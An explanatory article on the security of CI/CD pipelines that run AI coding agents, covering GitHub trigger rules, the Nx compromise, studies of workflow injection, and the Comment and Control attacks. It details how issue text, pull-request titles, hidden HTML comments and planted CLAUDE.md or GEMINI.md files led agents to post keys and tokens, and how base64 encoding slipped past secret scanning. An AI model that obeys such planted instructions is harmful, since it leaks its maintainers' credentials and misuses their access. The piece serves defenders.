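# Autonomous agents, untrusted code and credentials in build pipelines: what merge gates and other gates protect

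## How an automated pipeline runs code and holds credentials

In continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), an automated system called a pipeline builds, tests and publishes software whenever someone changes it. The pipeline runs code, often newly written, and holds credentials, because publishing a package or updating a website requires a password, a token or a signing key. Software projects have recently begun to add AI agents to their pipelines. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or the interface of the platform that hosts the code. It often reads text from strangers, and it has whatever access the pipeline gives it. The security question is what an outsider can reach by sending code or text to the pipeline, and which conditions, called gates, prevent it.

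### Repositories, workflows and runners

The main case here is GitHub, a platform where companies and volunteers keep and publish software. A repository contains a project's files and the history of every revision. A branch is a parallel version of those files inside the same repository, where people can work without changing the main version. A fork is a personal copy of someone else's repository, which the person who made the copy can change freely without affecting the original. Pushing changes to a branch requires write access to the repository, but any user can fork a public repository.

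A contributor who wants the original project to adopt some changes opens a pull request, a proposal that the repository's collaborators accept or reject. If they accept it, they merge it, which applies the changes from the contributor's branch or fork to a branch of the project. Anyone can also open an issue in a public repository to report a bug or suggest an improvement. Outsiders can therefore ordinarily submit code through a pull request, or text alone through an issue.

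GitHub Actions is GitHub's pipeline service. It runs workflows, which are files of automated steps that a project keeps in its repository next to the code. Each workflow starts when a certain event, called its trigger, occurs. The trigger can be a new issue, a new pull request, a push to a branch or a scheduled time. A workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job is a group of steps that run on the same machine, normally in order, so a step can read files that earlier steps wrote. A step is either a script or an "action", a reusable component that the project may have taken from someone else.

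The machine that runs a job is called a runner. GitHub provides hosted runners, which are virtual machines, and every workflow run gets a fresh one. A project that needs unusual hardware or another operating system can connect its own machine, in its data centre or cloud account, as a self-hosted runner. The project must then make sure that one job leaves nothing behind for the next. GitLab and other platforms have the same parts, though some of the names differ. A GitLab project defines its jobs in a pipeline file, runners execute them, and variables supply them with passwords and keys. GitLab calls a pull request a "merge request".

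### What a job receives

A secret is a credential, such as a cloud key or a package-publishing token, that the platform stores and hands to jobs. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a secret can belong to a single repository, to an organisation that can share it among many repositories, or to an environment, which is GitHub's term for a deployment target such as a production server. A job gets a secret only if the workflow file names that secret. GitHub then passes the value to a step as an input or as an environment variable, a named value that programs on the machine can read.

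GitHub also creates a new repository token, called GITHUB_TOKEN, for each job, so nobody has to store one. The token is limited to the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes, which on a hosted runner takes six hours at most. If the token's permissions allow, the job can use it to act on the repository, for example to post a comment, push a branch or open a pull request.

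The credentials a job receives depend on its trigger. The ordinary `pull_request` trigger runs the pull request's own version of the workflow file, so an outsider submitting from a fork can rewrite the steps. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the job therefore gets a read-only repository token and no other secrets. The `pull_request_target` trigger instead takes the workflow file from the project's default branch and grants secrets and a token that can write. Projects use it to label or triage outside contributions, which is safe unless the job also runs the fork's code, a mistake called a pwn request. GitHub has added a default policy to block this trigger in public repositories that have no applicable policy of their own. For now, the policy only records which runs it would have stopped, but GitHub will begin enforcing it for affected repositories on December 2,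 2026.

GitHub withholds secrets when a workflow's trigger comes from a fork, but an issue does not come from a fork, so these restrictions do not apply. A job that starts because a stranger opened an issue can receive every secret named in its workflow file, along with a repository token with write access. This was reasonable while such jobs ran only fixed scripts by the project's maintainers, since the stranger's text was just data to sort or count. It is much riskier when an agent reads the issue and acts on it.

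### Agents in the pipeline

Agents do four main kinds of work in pipelines. In triage, they read incoming issues and label or answer them. In review, they read pull requests and comment on the code. In repair, they edit files to fix bugs or failing tests. In release work, they help to prepare new versions. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small triage workflow adapted from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opens an issue, a first job inserts the issue's title and body into the agent's prompt, along with the maintainers' request to choose suitable labels. A second job applies the labels from the agent's answer. The agent in such a workflow may also inherit the job's files, token permissions and external credentials, whether or not the task needs them.

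These workflows are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI-powered pipelines, reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action, and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Claude Code Action is Anthropic's ready-made component for running its coding agent in a workflow. These are counts of files, some of which may never run, and one repository may contain several.

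Wang and colleagues got a smaller figure with a different method. They collected about a thousand actions that looked AI-related and found 13,392 workflows that use them, in 10,792 repositories. They call all of these workflows agentic, which may be too broad. Of the 1,033 actions they could analyse, they classed 160 as agentic, 572 as LLM-assisted (these typically only return text), and 301 as containing no language model. Neither total shows how many of the workflows can be started by an outsider rather than only by a project's own members.

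The characteristic attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In the label-choosing workflow, the maintainers' request and the stranger's issue reach the model in the same prompt. An issue could describe a real bug, then tell whoever handles it to copy some of the machine's settings into a public reply. A human maintainer would find the request odd, and a model may refuse it too. Isbarov and colleagues report that the most capable models increasingly resist instructions in the body of an issue or pull request, but some of the models they tested complied. They assume an attacker who cannot push to the main branch, read any secret or use an administrator's account, and can only submit material through public channels.

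### One repository, four moments

A hypothetical company maintains tidecal, a library that computes tide tables, in a public GitHub repository. Whenever anyone opens an issue, a workflow starts a job on the company's own runner, a machine in its office that can reach an internal store of test data. In that job, an agent reads the issue, writes a fix, runs the tests and opens a pull request. The job has a repository token that can push branches and open pull requests, and a secret key for the service that supplies the model. When a change merges into the main branch, another workflow builds the package and uses a publishing token to publish it to a public registry, from which other people's programs install it. The company has not yet decided where to put its gates.

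A change to tidecal can have effects when an event starts a job, when the job runs, when the change merges, and when the result is released.

**The event starts a job.** When a stranger opens an issue, the company's machine starts a job that has credentials. The stranger has chosen when the job runs and what its agent will read, and the company is already paying for the model. The company can put an approval gate here, which requires a person to agree before anything proceeds. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* describes one such gate, in which a maintainer with write access may have to inspect an outsider's pull request, especially any changes to the workflow files, before its workflows run. Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding this approval prevents credential theft, misleading reviews and model charges, because the agent never starts. Once the maintainer approves, however,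 the gate does not limit the agent or remove anything harmful from the contribution.

This gate would not help tidecal, because its job starts from an issue, not from a fork's pull request. The company could instead use an allow list like the one in GitHub's Actions policies, which controls who may trigger workflows and which events may run them. Some actions check who triggered them, but Wang and colleagues found an explicit check in only 21 of the 1,033 they analysed.

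**The job runs.** The agent works through its tools, and the tests execute the code it has just written. No one has reviewed or merged that code yet, but whatever runs on the machine can already read the files there, open network connections and use any credentials within its reach. Rejecting the pull request the next morning won't recover a key that was sent out overnight. This stage needs a capability gate, a technical limit on what a job can do or reach, regardless of what its code or agent attempts. One example is the read-only token that GitHub issues for a fork's pull request. The company could also cut the runner off from the internal network or take away the agent's shell, though without a shell the agent could no longer run tidecal's tests.

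**The change merges.** The fix becomes part of the main branch, and everyone who builds tidecal from then on gets it. An administrator can make a branch protected, which means that a change must meet certain conditions before it enters the branch. Each of these conditions is a merge gate. The usual ones on GitHub are an approving review by a collaborator and required status checks, such as a passing test run.

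Most events that a job causes with GitHub's repository token start no new workflow run. If the agent's job merged its own pull request with this token, the change would enter tidecal's main branch, but the publishing workflow would not run. If a maintainer merges the pull request under their own account, the workflow runs and publishes the package. The agent's pull request would also not start a separate test workflow, even if the company had written one. GitHub introduced this rule to stop workflows from starting one another in an endless loop, so it is not a merge gate, though it can look like one. It exempts two triggers that exist for starting workflows on request, and it covers only the repository token. If the company gave its agent a personal access token (a credential that belongs to a user's account), a stranger's issue could lead to a published package without anyone looking at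 the change.

**The result is released.** The registry now offers the new version, and users begin to run the fix. At this point, as Isbarov and colleagues point out, a compromise of an open-source project reaches every downstream user of its published packages. Publishing can also require approval. If the company stores tidecal's publishing token as an environment secret and names required reviewers for that environment, then under GitHub's documented rule the publishing job cannot read the token until one of them approves. A merge would still start the job, but the job would wait for that approval. By refusing, the reviewers would keep a bad version out of the registry, but they would not protect the model key or the internal test data, which the agent's job could already access before there was a pull request to review.

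## What counts as running untrusted code

Whoever determines what tidecal's job does can use the model key and read the internal test data, even if nothing they wrote is merged. Untrusted code is therefore anything that can determine what a job does and whose author is not entitled to the job's credentials. The file type and the author's intentions don't matter. A volunteer's honest bug fix is untrusted code in a job that holds tidecal's publishing token, because the company never meant to give the volunteer that token. In a job with no credentials and no access to anything private, the same fix can do little harm beyond wasting computing time.

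Almost any input influences a job a little, but input becomes code only when its author can make the job perform operations that the maintainers did not choose. For example, a script that counts the words in an issue prints a higher number for a longer issue, but the issue's author cannot make it do anything except count.

Fetching a stranger's files is also different from executing them. The files do nothing on the runner's disk until a program treats them as instructions. GitHub Security Lab, the platform's security research team, lists some jobs that can safely fetch an outsider's pull request, such as comparing the old and new versions or searching the source for a pattern. Building or testing the pull request is unsafe because it runs the build script and tests that the pull request supplies. The pull request's author can rewrite the script or add an attack as a new test.

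### Two triggers for the same pull request

For the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub takes the workflow file from a merge commit, a trial combination of the proposed changes with their target branch. An outsider who submits from a fork controls that commit, so GitHub lets the outsider's code run but strictly limits what it could steal. GitHub may also hold the run for a maintainer's approval, mainly to keep strangers from using up computing time.

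The privileges of `pull_request_target` are safe only if the job runs only the project's own code. The standard checkout step helps because, unless the workflow specifies otherwise, it copies files onto the runner from the repository's default branch, which is also where the workflow file comes from.

A pwn request usually starts when a maintainer wants to test outside contributions but the tests need a secret, such as a password for a private package registry. The maintainer chooses `pull_request_target` to get the secret. The default checkout would test the project's existing code, so the maintainer tells the checkout step to fetch the pull request instead. GitHub points out that no untrusted code has run yet. The next step runs the test command, which the fork now defines, and the contributor's code executes with the project's credentials.

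Leaving secrets out of the workflow file does not make this safe. GitHub Security Lab notes that the job still holds the repository token, which any program running in the job may be able to read. The same mistake is possible with any trigger that grants credentials, including a comment on an issue or the completion of another workflow.

The safer design uses two workflows. The first builds and tests the contribution under `pull_request`, without credentials, and saves its results as files. The second has credentials and starts when the first finishes. It can read a test score from those files and post it as a comment. But if it runs a program that the first workflow built, the outsider's code again runs with credentials.

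Attackers search for vulnerable `pull_request_target` workflows in bulk. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026), a Japanese trade press report, describes a campaign in which one account sent more than 475 malicious pull requests within 26 hours in April 2026. The security company Wiz traced the campaign back to March 11, counted over 500 pull requests from six accounts, and put the success rate below 10 percent. Most of the targeted projects had taken precautions, such as limiting the job's permissions, and suffered no damage.

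### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the Nx team's security advisory with a detailed timeline. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the team's post-mortem, describes the steps of the attack.

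On August 21, the team merged a workflow that checked whether pull-request titles followed the project's format. It used `pull_request_target`, and one of its steps printed the title with a shell command. GitHub inserted the title into the command before the shell read it, so the shell executed any shell syntax in the title. The attacker could therefore run code by putting it in the title, even if the job never checked out a fork.

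That evening, someone pointed out the flaw in a post on X. The next afternoon, the team removed the workflow from the main branch and turned on CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, which reported no critical vulnerabilities. They thought the danger was small because the title workflow used no secrets. But older branches still contained the workflow, and at that time GitHub ran `pull_request_target` workflows from whichever branch the pull request targeted. The job also had a repository token with write access.

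On August 24, an attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title, probably aimed at one of the outdated branches. According to Strumpflohner, the commands extracted the repository token and used it to create a branch in which a malicious script replaced one of the project's own. They then started the publishing workflow on that branch through GitHub's API, which was possible because the workflow allowed manual starts. The workflow held the npm token, which the malicious script sent to the attacker. Two days later, the attacker used the token to publish the infected packages from outside the pipeline. The packages stayed available for about four hours.

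The two accounts agree on this sequence, though the advisory gives several steps only as what the team believed at the time. They differ on why the token had write access. The advisory attributes it to the trigger. Strumpflohner attributes it to a repository setting: GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but Nx's older repository still had the permissive default. Either way, a read-only token could not have created the branch or started the publishing workflow.

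The title workflow and the publishing workflow both ran untrusted code, because an outsider determined what each one did. The title workflow was not strictly a pwn request, since it did not run checked-out code from a fork, and a reviewer who looked only for that pattern would have passed it. The publishing workflow came closer, because it ran an outsider's script while holding a secret. Branch protection covered the main branch throughout, but the attacker never needed to change that branch.

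The team then removed the workflow from every old branch and began requiring approval before any outside contributor's workflows run. It also replaced its npm tokens with npm's trusted publishing, in which the registry checks the identity of the publishing workflow, so there is no stored token to steal.

### GitHub's new defaults

GitHub now has two protections against pwn requests. The first is in its checkout action, which won't fetch a fork's pull request into a privileged job unless the workflow's author turns on an option called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`. GitHub chose the name so that reviewers and scanning tools would notice it. The protection covers only that action and only pull requests from forks, so it doesn't stop a workflow from fetching the same code with an ordinary git command or downloading a program that another job built from it.

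The second is the policy that blocks `pull_request_target` by default. GitHub first planned to enforce it on November 2, 2026. On that day, it postponed enforcement to December 2 and scheduled two-hour trial periods on November 9 and 16, during which blocked workflows would fail with an error message (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). The notice gives only the plan, and whether the block took effect on December 2 is unconfirmed.

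The block does not apply to private or internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, which organisations run on their own machines. A public project that needs the trigger can allow it by writing its own policy, which can be limited to particular workflow files.

The default block would have stopped Nx's title workflow, unless the team had explicitly allowed the trigger. The checkout protection would have made no difference, because the title workflow did not need to fetch the fork's code. Attackers can no longer use vulnerable workflow files left on outdated branches, because GitHub now takes the workflow file from the default branch, whichever branch the pull request targets. But if a project allows the trigger for a harmless labelling job and then inserts a pull request title into a shell command, it has the same vulnerability that Nx had. Neither the default block nor the checkout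 protection affects a job like tidecal's, which starts from an issue.

### Install scripts and configuration files

Installing an npm package can run code, because the package can include scripts that run before or after its installation. Anyone who can add a dependency to a project can therefore run code on the machine that installs it. A privileged job that fetches a fork's pull request and installs its dependencies has executed untrusted code, even if it never starts the build.

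The malicious Nx versions used such a script. It searched the user's files for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public repository under the victim's account. Some victims had no project that used Nx and had only opened their editor, VS Code. The team found that its extension for that editor installed the latest version of the package just to look up the version number.

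Linting a contribution can run untrusted code through the linter's configuration file, even though a linter checks source code for errors and bad style without running it. GitHub warns that configuration files in a contribution can run an attacker's code, even without an obvious build step. Some linters load whatever extensions the configuration names, and others accept a configuration that is itself a program. A configuration file counts as data only if all it can do is switch built-in rules on and off. GitHub Security Lab gives a job that reformats contributed code as an example of safe handling, but the job is safe only if the contribution cannot configure the formatter to load code.

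### Issue text and model output

An issue title is untrusted code under the definition above when an agent with a shell reads it. The shell in the Nx workflow was certain to run whatever syntax the title contained, whereas a model may refuse to follow the title's instructions. That lowers the attacker's chances, but a job with no other protection still lets a stranger try to control what it does. If the agent has no tools and its answer appears only as a comment, the stranger can influence only the comment.

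A model's answer can itself become code if a later step executes it. One of GitHub's official workflow templates asked a model to summarise each new issue, then inserted the summary, between quotation marks, into a shell command that posted it as a comment. Wang and colleagues point out that a single quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text, and the shell would treat the rest as commands. The model needed no tools for this attack, because a stranger only had to get it to write a suitable sentence. Even an ordinary apostrophe could have broken the command. This is the same flaw as in Nx, but with a model between the outsider's text and the shell. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged still used the old version.

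An official example workflow for Google's Gemini CLI had a milder flaw. The model returned an issue number and a list of labels, and a script applied the labels to that issue. The script checked the labels but not the number, so a stranger could write an issue that made the script relabel a different one. The stranger could redirect the maintainers' operation but not add a new one. Google changed the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw.

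Wang and colleagues call this class of flaw Agentic Workflow Injection. It occurs when an outsider's text reaches an agent's prompt and then affects what the agent or the rest of the workflow does. In one pattern, which they call "Prompt-to-Agent", the text may steer an agent that has tools. In the other, "Prompt-to-Script", the text affects the model's output, and a later script acts on that output. The Codex triage workflow described earlier has both, since its second job applies whatever labels the agent returned.

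A program called TaintAWI looks for such flaws by analysing workflow files without running them. It marks as tainted every value an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and follows it through the workflow. If a tainted value enters a model's prompt, the program marks the model's output as tainted too. It reports a workflow when tainted text reaches an agent with tools, or when tainted output reaches a script that can change something. It drops the report if a guard keeps outsiders from starting the agent, for example a check that whoever triggered the workflow is a project member. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard.

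The program found a tainted path in 881 of the 13,392 workflows the researchers had collected, and 362 of those (41 percent) had an effective guard. Most of these guards came from the AI action itself, and only 56 workflows had one written by their own authors. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or about 3.7 percent of the whole collection. Nobody had reported 343 of these before. The researchers prioritized disclosing 187 of them and received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24.

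| Among the 496 cases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Script | 419 | 84.5% |
| Prompt-to-Agent | 103 | 20.8% |
| Both patterns | 26 | 5.2% |
| Outsider's text came from an issue's title or body | 429 | 86.5% |
| Outsider's text came from a pull request's title or body | 50 | 10.1% |

Most of the cases involve issue text, so GitHub's block on `pull_request_target` will leave most of them as they are.

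The researchers judged the 496 cases exploitable by reading the workflows, not by running live attacks. TaintAWI assumes that an attacker who influences the prompt also influences the output, but the attack would fail if the model ignored the injected text. Of the 496 cases, 393 use GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which the researchers class as returning text rather than acting as an agent. When the researchers checked 400 warnings that only other scanners had raised, they found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

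They advise workflow authors to give the agent only the issue number and let it fetch the issue's text with a restricted command. This keeps text written by a stranger out of the maintainers' prompt, but the text still reaches the model.

### Instruction files from unmerged contributions

Coding agents read instruction files that describe a project's conventions, such as how to run the tests or which style to follow. Anthropic's agent reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md and Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md. The agent treats such a file as coming from the people it works for. If an outsider adds one to a pull request and the job checks out that pull request, the agent loads the outsider's instructions before it reviews the code.

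An instruction file is plain text that no interpreter runs, but it counts as untrusted code because it can determine what the agent does with the job's credentials. GitHub tells maintainers to turn off the checkout protection only if the workflow treats the fetched code as data and never executes it. Instruction files make this advice easy to misapply, because a maintainer whose agent only reads and comments on contributions could believe in good faith that the workflow meets the condition.

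Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to measure how much the route of delivery matters. For each run, the program creates a temporary public repository, installs a real workflow with its secrets, and submits a malicious pull request, issue or comment. It waits for the workflow to finish, checks the result and deletes the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The program looked for any traces an attack left on GitHub, such as a token in a comment. For attacks that succeeded if a reviewing agent missed a planted flaw, another model judged the review, and the researchers checked each reported verdict themselves.

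The researchers used real repositories because simulations give the wrong answer too often. A simulated tool returns an invented reply, so a credential that would be on a real runner is missing. Of the 69 attack attempts they compared, 14 worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, a widely used simulated benchmark, missed 10 of these, and two others, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14. A live test can also rule an attack out. One attack hid commands in the output of a failing test and worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the same attack came from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case.

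The table shows how many kinds of attack succeeded against each model. The two attacks that used instruction files told the agent to reveal a credential and to overlook a planted flaw.

| Model | Through pull-request or issue text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
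| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but four of those six followed both instruction files. The clearest comparison put the same request for the Gemini key in two places. Against each of three Gemini models, it failed in all five runs when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md. Rewording made no difference in a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where all ten paraphrases of each of two attacks worked through CLAUDE.md and failed through the description.

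Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their makers, resisted both routes. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini tested, followed the instructions in both files. Isbarov and colleagues therefore warn defenders not to assume that the next model will solve the problem. Their experiment cannot show whether the resistance came from general ability, training or the instructions built into each product.

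Every attack on GitHub succeeded in either all five runs or none, but five runs leave wide uncertainty about the true success rate. At 95 percent confidence, the rate could be as high as 43.4 percent after five failures, or as low as 56.6 percent after five successes. The two rows with no successes are good evidence that those attacks work less often on those models, but an attacker who can open many pull requests needs only one to succeed.

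The table also leaves out some attacks through ordinary text. One ran up the owner's bill by filling a pull request's description with as much text as GitHub allows, and it worked on every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.7. In another, a request in an issue led a Cline agent running GPT-4o mini to list the owner's private repositories in its public reply.

The choice of trigger also limits how far the results apply. The researchers changed the Gemini workflow from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` so that it would receive secrets for a fork's contribution. The Claude and Codex review workflows kept `pull_request`. GitHub withholds secrets, including the model key, when that trigger runs on a fork's contribution, so those results apply to outside contributions only where a project supplies the key in some other way. Once the agent is running, the safer `pull_request` trigger does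 not stop the file from steering it.

Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using workflows they wrote. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on both platforms when delivered through CLAUDE.md. When delivered through the contribution's text, both failed every time on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the text alone made the agent reveal a token in all five runs and overlook the planted flaw in one. The researchers suspect that the agent there gives a contributor's description the same authority as the project's instructions, but they did not inspect it closely enough to be sure.

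## Which credentials a job can reach

When an injected instruction works, the damage depends on what the job can reach, which is often more than it is meant to use. Tidecal's job needs its model key only to send requests to the model. The agent's shell and the tests don't need the key, but they may be able to read it because they run on the same machine as the agent, usually under the same user account.

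Besides the repository's files, a runner may receive the repository token, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). A workflow's author usually adds each of these for a particular step, but an attacker who controls one step can look for all of them.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

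The compiler was a deputy because it acted for the user, and it was confused because it used its own permission to carry out the user's request. It never had to specify which permission it was using, or for whom. Permissions that apply automatically to everything a program does are called ambient authority.

An agent with a shell is a confused deputy with a lot of ambient authority. It works for the maintainers but also reads text from strangers, and the commands it runs normally inherit the job's permissions. A stranger can influence which commands the agent runs by opening an issue, while the user in Hardy's confused deputy example could influence only a file name.

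Microsoft found an attack of this kind in a fork of a large open-source documentation project. A workflow started an agent for each new issue, and the agent could search the repository, read files and open pull requests. Someone submitted an issue that asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and gave the agent exact steps to follow. The agent added hidden HTML to a documentation page and opened a pull request. If a maintainer had merged and published it, the page would have stolen visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test the method. The attacker never obtained a credential from the job, but the agent used the job's write access for them, so keeping a token secret does not prevent its misuse.

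Hardy's remedy was to send the permission with the request. A user who names a file would also hand over the right to write to it, and the compiler would use that right instead of its own. GitHub does something similar when it gives a fork's pull request a read-only token. According to *Copilot or Coconspirator*, a blog post about attacks on GitHub's coding agent, GitHub also restricts pull requests from Dependabot, its service for updating dependencies. Workflows that those pull requests start get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, in case an updated dependency is malicious. GitHub does not reduce a job's permissions in this way when a stranger's issue starts it.

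### Where credentials lie during a job

Many credentials are in environment variables. A program normally passes a copy of its environment to each program it starts, so a key can pass from the agent to its shell and then to the tests. The agent's developers can remove the key from the copy the shell receives. But the agent still needs the key, and Linux ordinarily lets a process read the starting environment of another process that belongs to the same user. A command in the shell can then read the key from the agent's starting environment.

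Google's Gemini CLI removes the Gemini key from the environment of the commands it runs, but the GEMINI.md attack by Isbarov and colleagues read the key from the CLI's own process.

The checkout step can leave another credential on disk, because it saves the repository token in the local git configuration for later git commands. The token is only base64-encoded, so anyone who can read the file can decode it. Isbarov and colleagues found this route after sandbox and network restrictions had blocked three simpler attempts. In their Codex workflow, the sandbox let the agent read the configuration file. With GPT-4o mini as the model, a request in a pull request's description was enough to make the agent post the live token in a comment. A checkout setting stops the step from saving the token, and Google's workflow already used that setting.

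The researchers' tests also covered credentials in the runner's temporary folder and a GitHub command-line tool that was already logged in. An attacker who can run that tool does not need to find its token.

The runner program keeps secrets in memory because it must pass them to steps and hide them in logs. Code with administrator rights can search this memory. In March 2025, attackers tampered with `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that thousands of projects used, so that it took secrets from runner memory and printed them in encoded form in the job logs.

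A self-hosted runner in a cloud account may also have access to a metadata service. This is a network address where a virtual machine can get information about itself, including temporary credentials for any cloud role the company has assigned to it. A program on the machine can usually request those credentials without a password, so a job can read or change whatever the role allows even if the workflow file contains no cloud secret.

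Isbarov and colleagues counted ten attempts to take credentials, five of which succeeded. Both attempts against Codex worked, as did two of four against Gemini and one of three against Claude. The single attempt against Cline failed. The two Gemini successes were stages of one attack, so there were four separate successful attacks. Three used instruction files, and the fourth, the Codex attack described above, used ordinary pull request text.

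### Why simulated tests missed the attacks

These storage locations explain why the three simulated benchmarks missed most or all of the attacks that worked in GitInject's live runs. For example, when a model followed an instruction to read the git configuration, the simulated shell returned nothing, but a real runner returned a working token.

Simulations also predicted success for some attacks that failed on the live runner, possibly because the simulator lacked the runner's restrictions. These attacks tried to print a token from an environment variable or send data to an outside server, but the sandbox had removed the variable and network restrictions blocked the connection.

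| Simulator | Successful attacks it detected | Failed attacks it wrongly predicted would succeed | Agreement with live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The agreement figures are misleading because most of the attacks failed on GitHub. A program that always predicted failure would agree with 55 of the 69 live results (79.7 percent), the same number as InjecAgent and ToolEmu.

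The comparison does not measure how often simulations miss attacks in general. Isbarov and colleagues started with ten tasks, six of which depended on features of a live runner, and combined them with five models and two kinds of work. They kept the 69 combinations they could compare across all three simulators and GitHub. None of the benchmarks was designed to model a pipeline, and the researchers expect that adding realistic runner files would narrow the gap. Still, a clean result on one of these benchmarks does not show that an agent's credentials are safe.

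### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that run on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he developed them with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan called the method Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct infected machines. The attacker needs no such server here, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account of the attacks.

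| Agent | Entry point | Credentials exposed | Way out | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Anthropic key and repository token | Pull request comment and job log | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini key | Public issue comment | Accepted the report, paid $1,337 |
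| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including the repository token | File in a pull request | Closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |

The Claude workflow inserted the pull request's title into the agent's prompt, did not restrict the agent's tools and gave it the whole environment. In the title, Guan told Claude to list the running processes along with their environment variables. Claude did so and posted the credentials as a "security finding". Anthropic said the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command Guan had used to list processes and added security advice to the documentation. Guan pointed out that another command could read the same information from files.

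Guan set up a repository for the demonstration. An outsider could use this attack only if the project made its secrets available to forks, for example through `pull_request_target`.

The Gemini attack started from an issue, and the fork restriction does not apply to issues. Techzine reports that the injected text included a fake section of instructions. Gemini then posted its key as a comment that anyone could read.

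GitHub had given Copilot more protection, but Guan bypassed each part of it. He hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but the agent can read. A person still had to assign the issue to Copilot, but would have seen only a harmless request.

Copilot removed sensitive variables from the environment of its shell, but a command in the shell could still read them from the main program and from a helper process that supplied the agent's tools. The agent saved the output to a file in base64. GitHub's secret scanner checked the file before the push but found nothing, because it looks for recognisable patterns, such as the first letters of a token, which the encoding had hidden. The network firewall allowed the push because Copilot has to send its work to GitHub. The attacker could then download the file from the pull request and decode it.

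Masking secrets in job logs has the same weakness as the scanner. GitHub can replace a known value with asterisks, but it may miss the value if a program has encoded it or removed some characters. Masking helps against accidental disclosure, but code that can read a secret can usually change its form before printing it.

GitHub first told Guan that it already knew about the issue and could not reproduce the attack. Guan then sent the part of Copilot's code that filtered the variables, as evidence that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report, called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure further.

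### Long-lived secrets and short-lived identity

A stored API key or publishing token usually works until it expires or someone revokes it. The attacker in the Nx case stole an npm token on August 24 and could still publish with it two days later. Someone has to notice the theft before revoking the key, and any other workflow that uses it then needs a replacement. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for unusual use. These measures make a stolen key easier to detect and replace, but they do not protect the key during the job.

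Federated identity lets a job access other services without storing a long-lived key in GitHub's secret store, where an attacker could steal it. GitHub supports this through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity to another service. A job with the necessary permission requests a signed identity token from GitHub that names the job's repository and workflow. The job sends this token to a cloud provider or another service, which checks the signature and returns a temporary credential. If an attacker steals that credential, it soon stops working.

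The job must still be able to request the identity token, and GitHub supplies the address and credential for the request as environment variables. An attacker who can read both variables while they are valid can make the same request. The outside service can confirm which workflow the identity belongs to, but not whether a stranger has used an issue to take control of the agent in that workflow.

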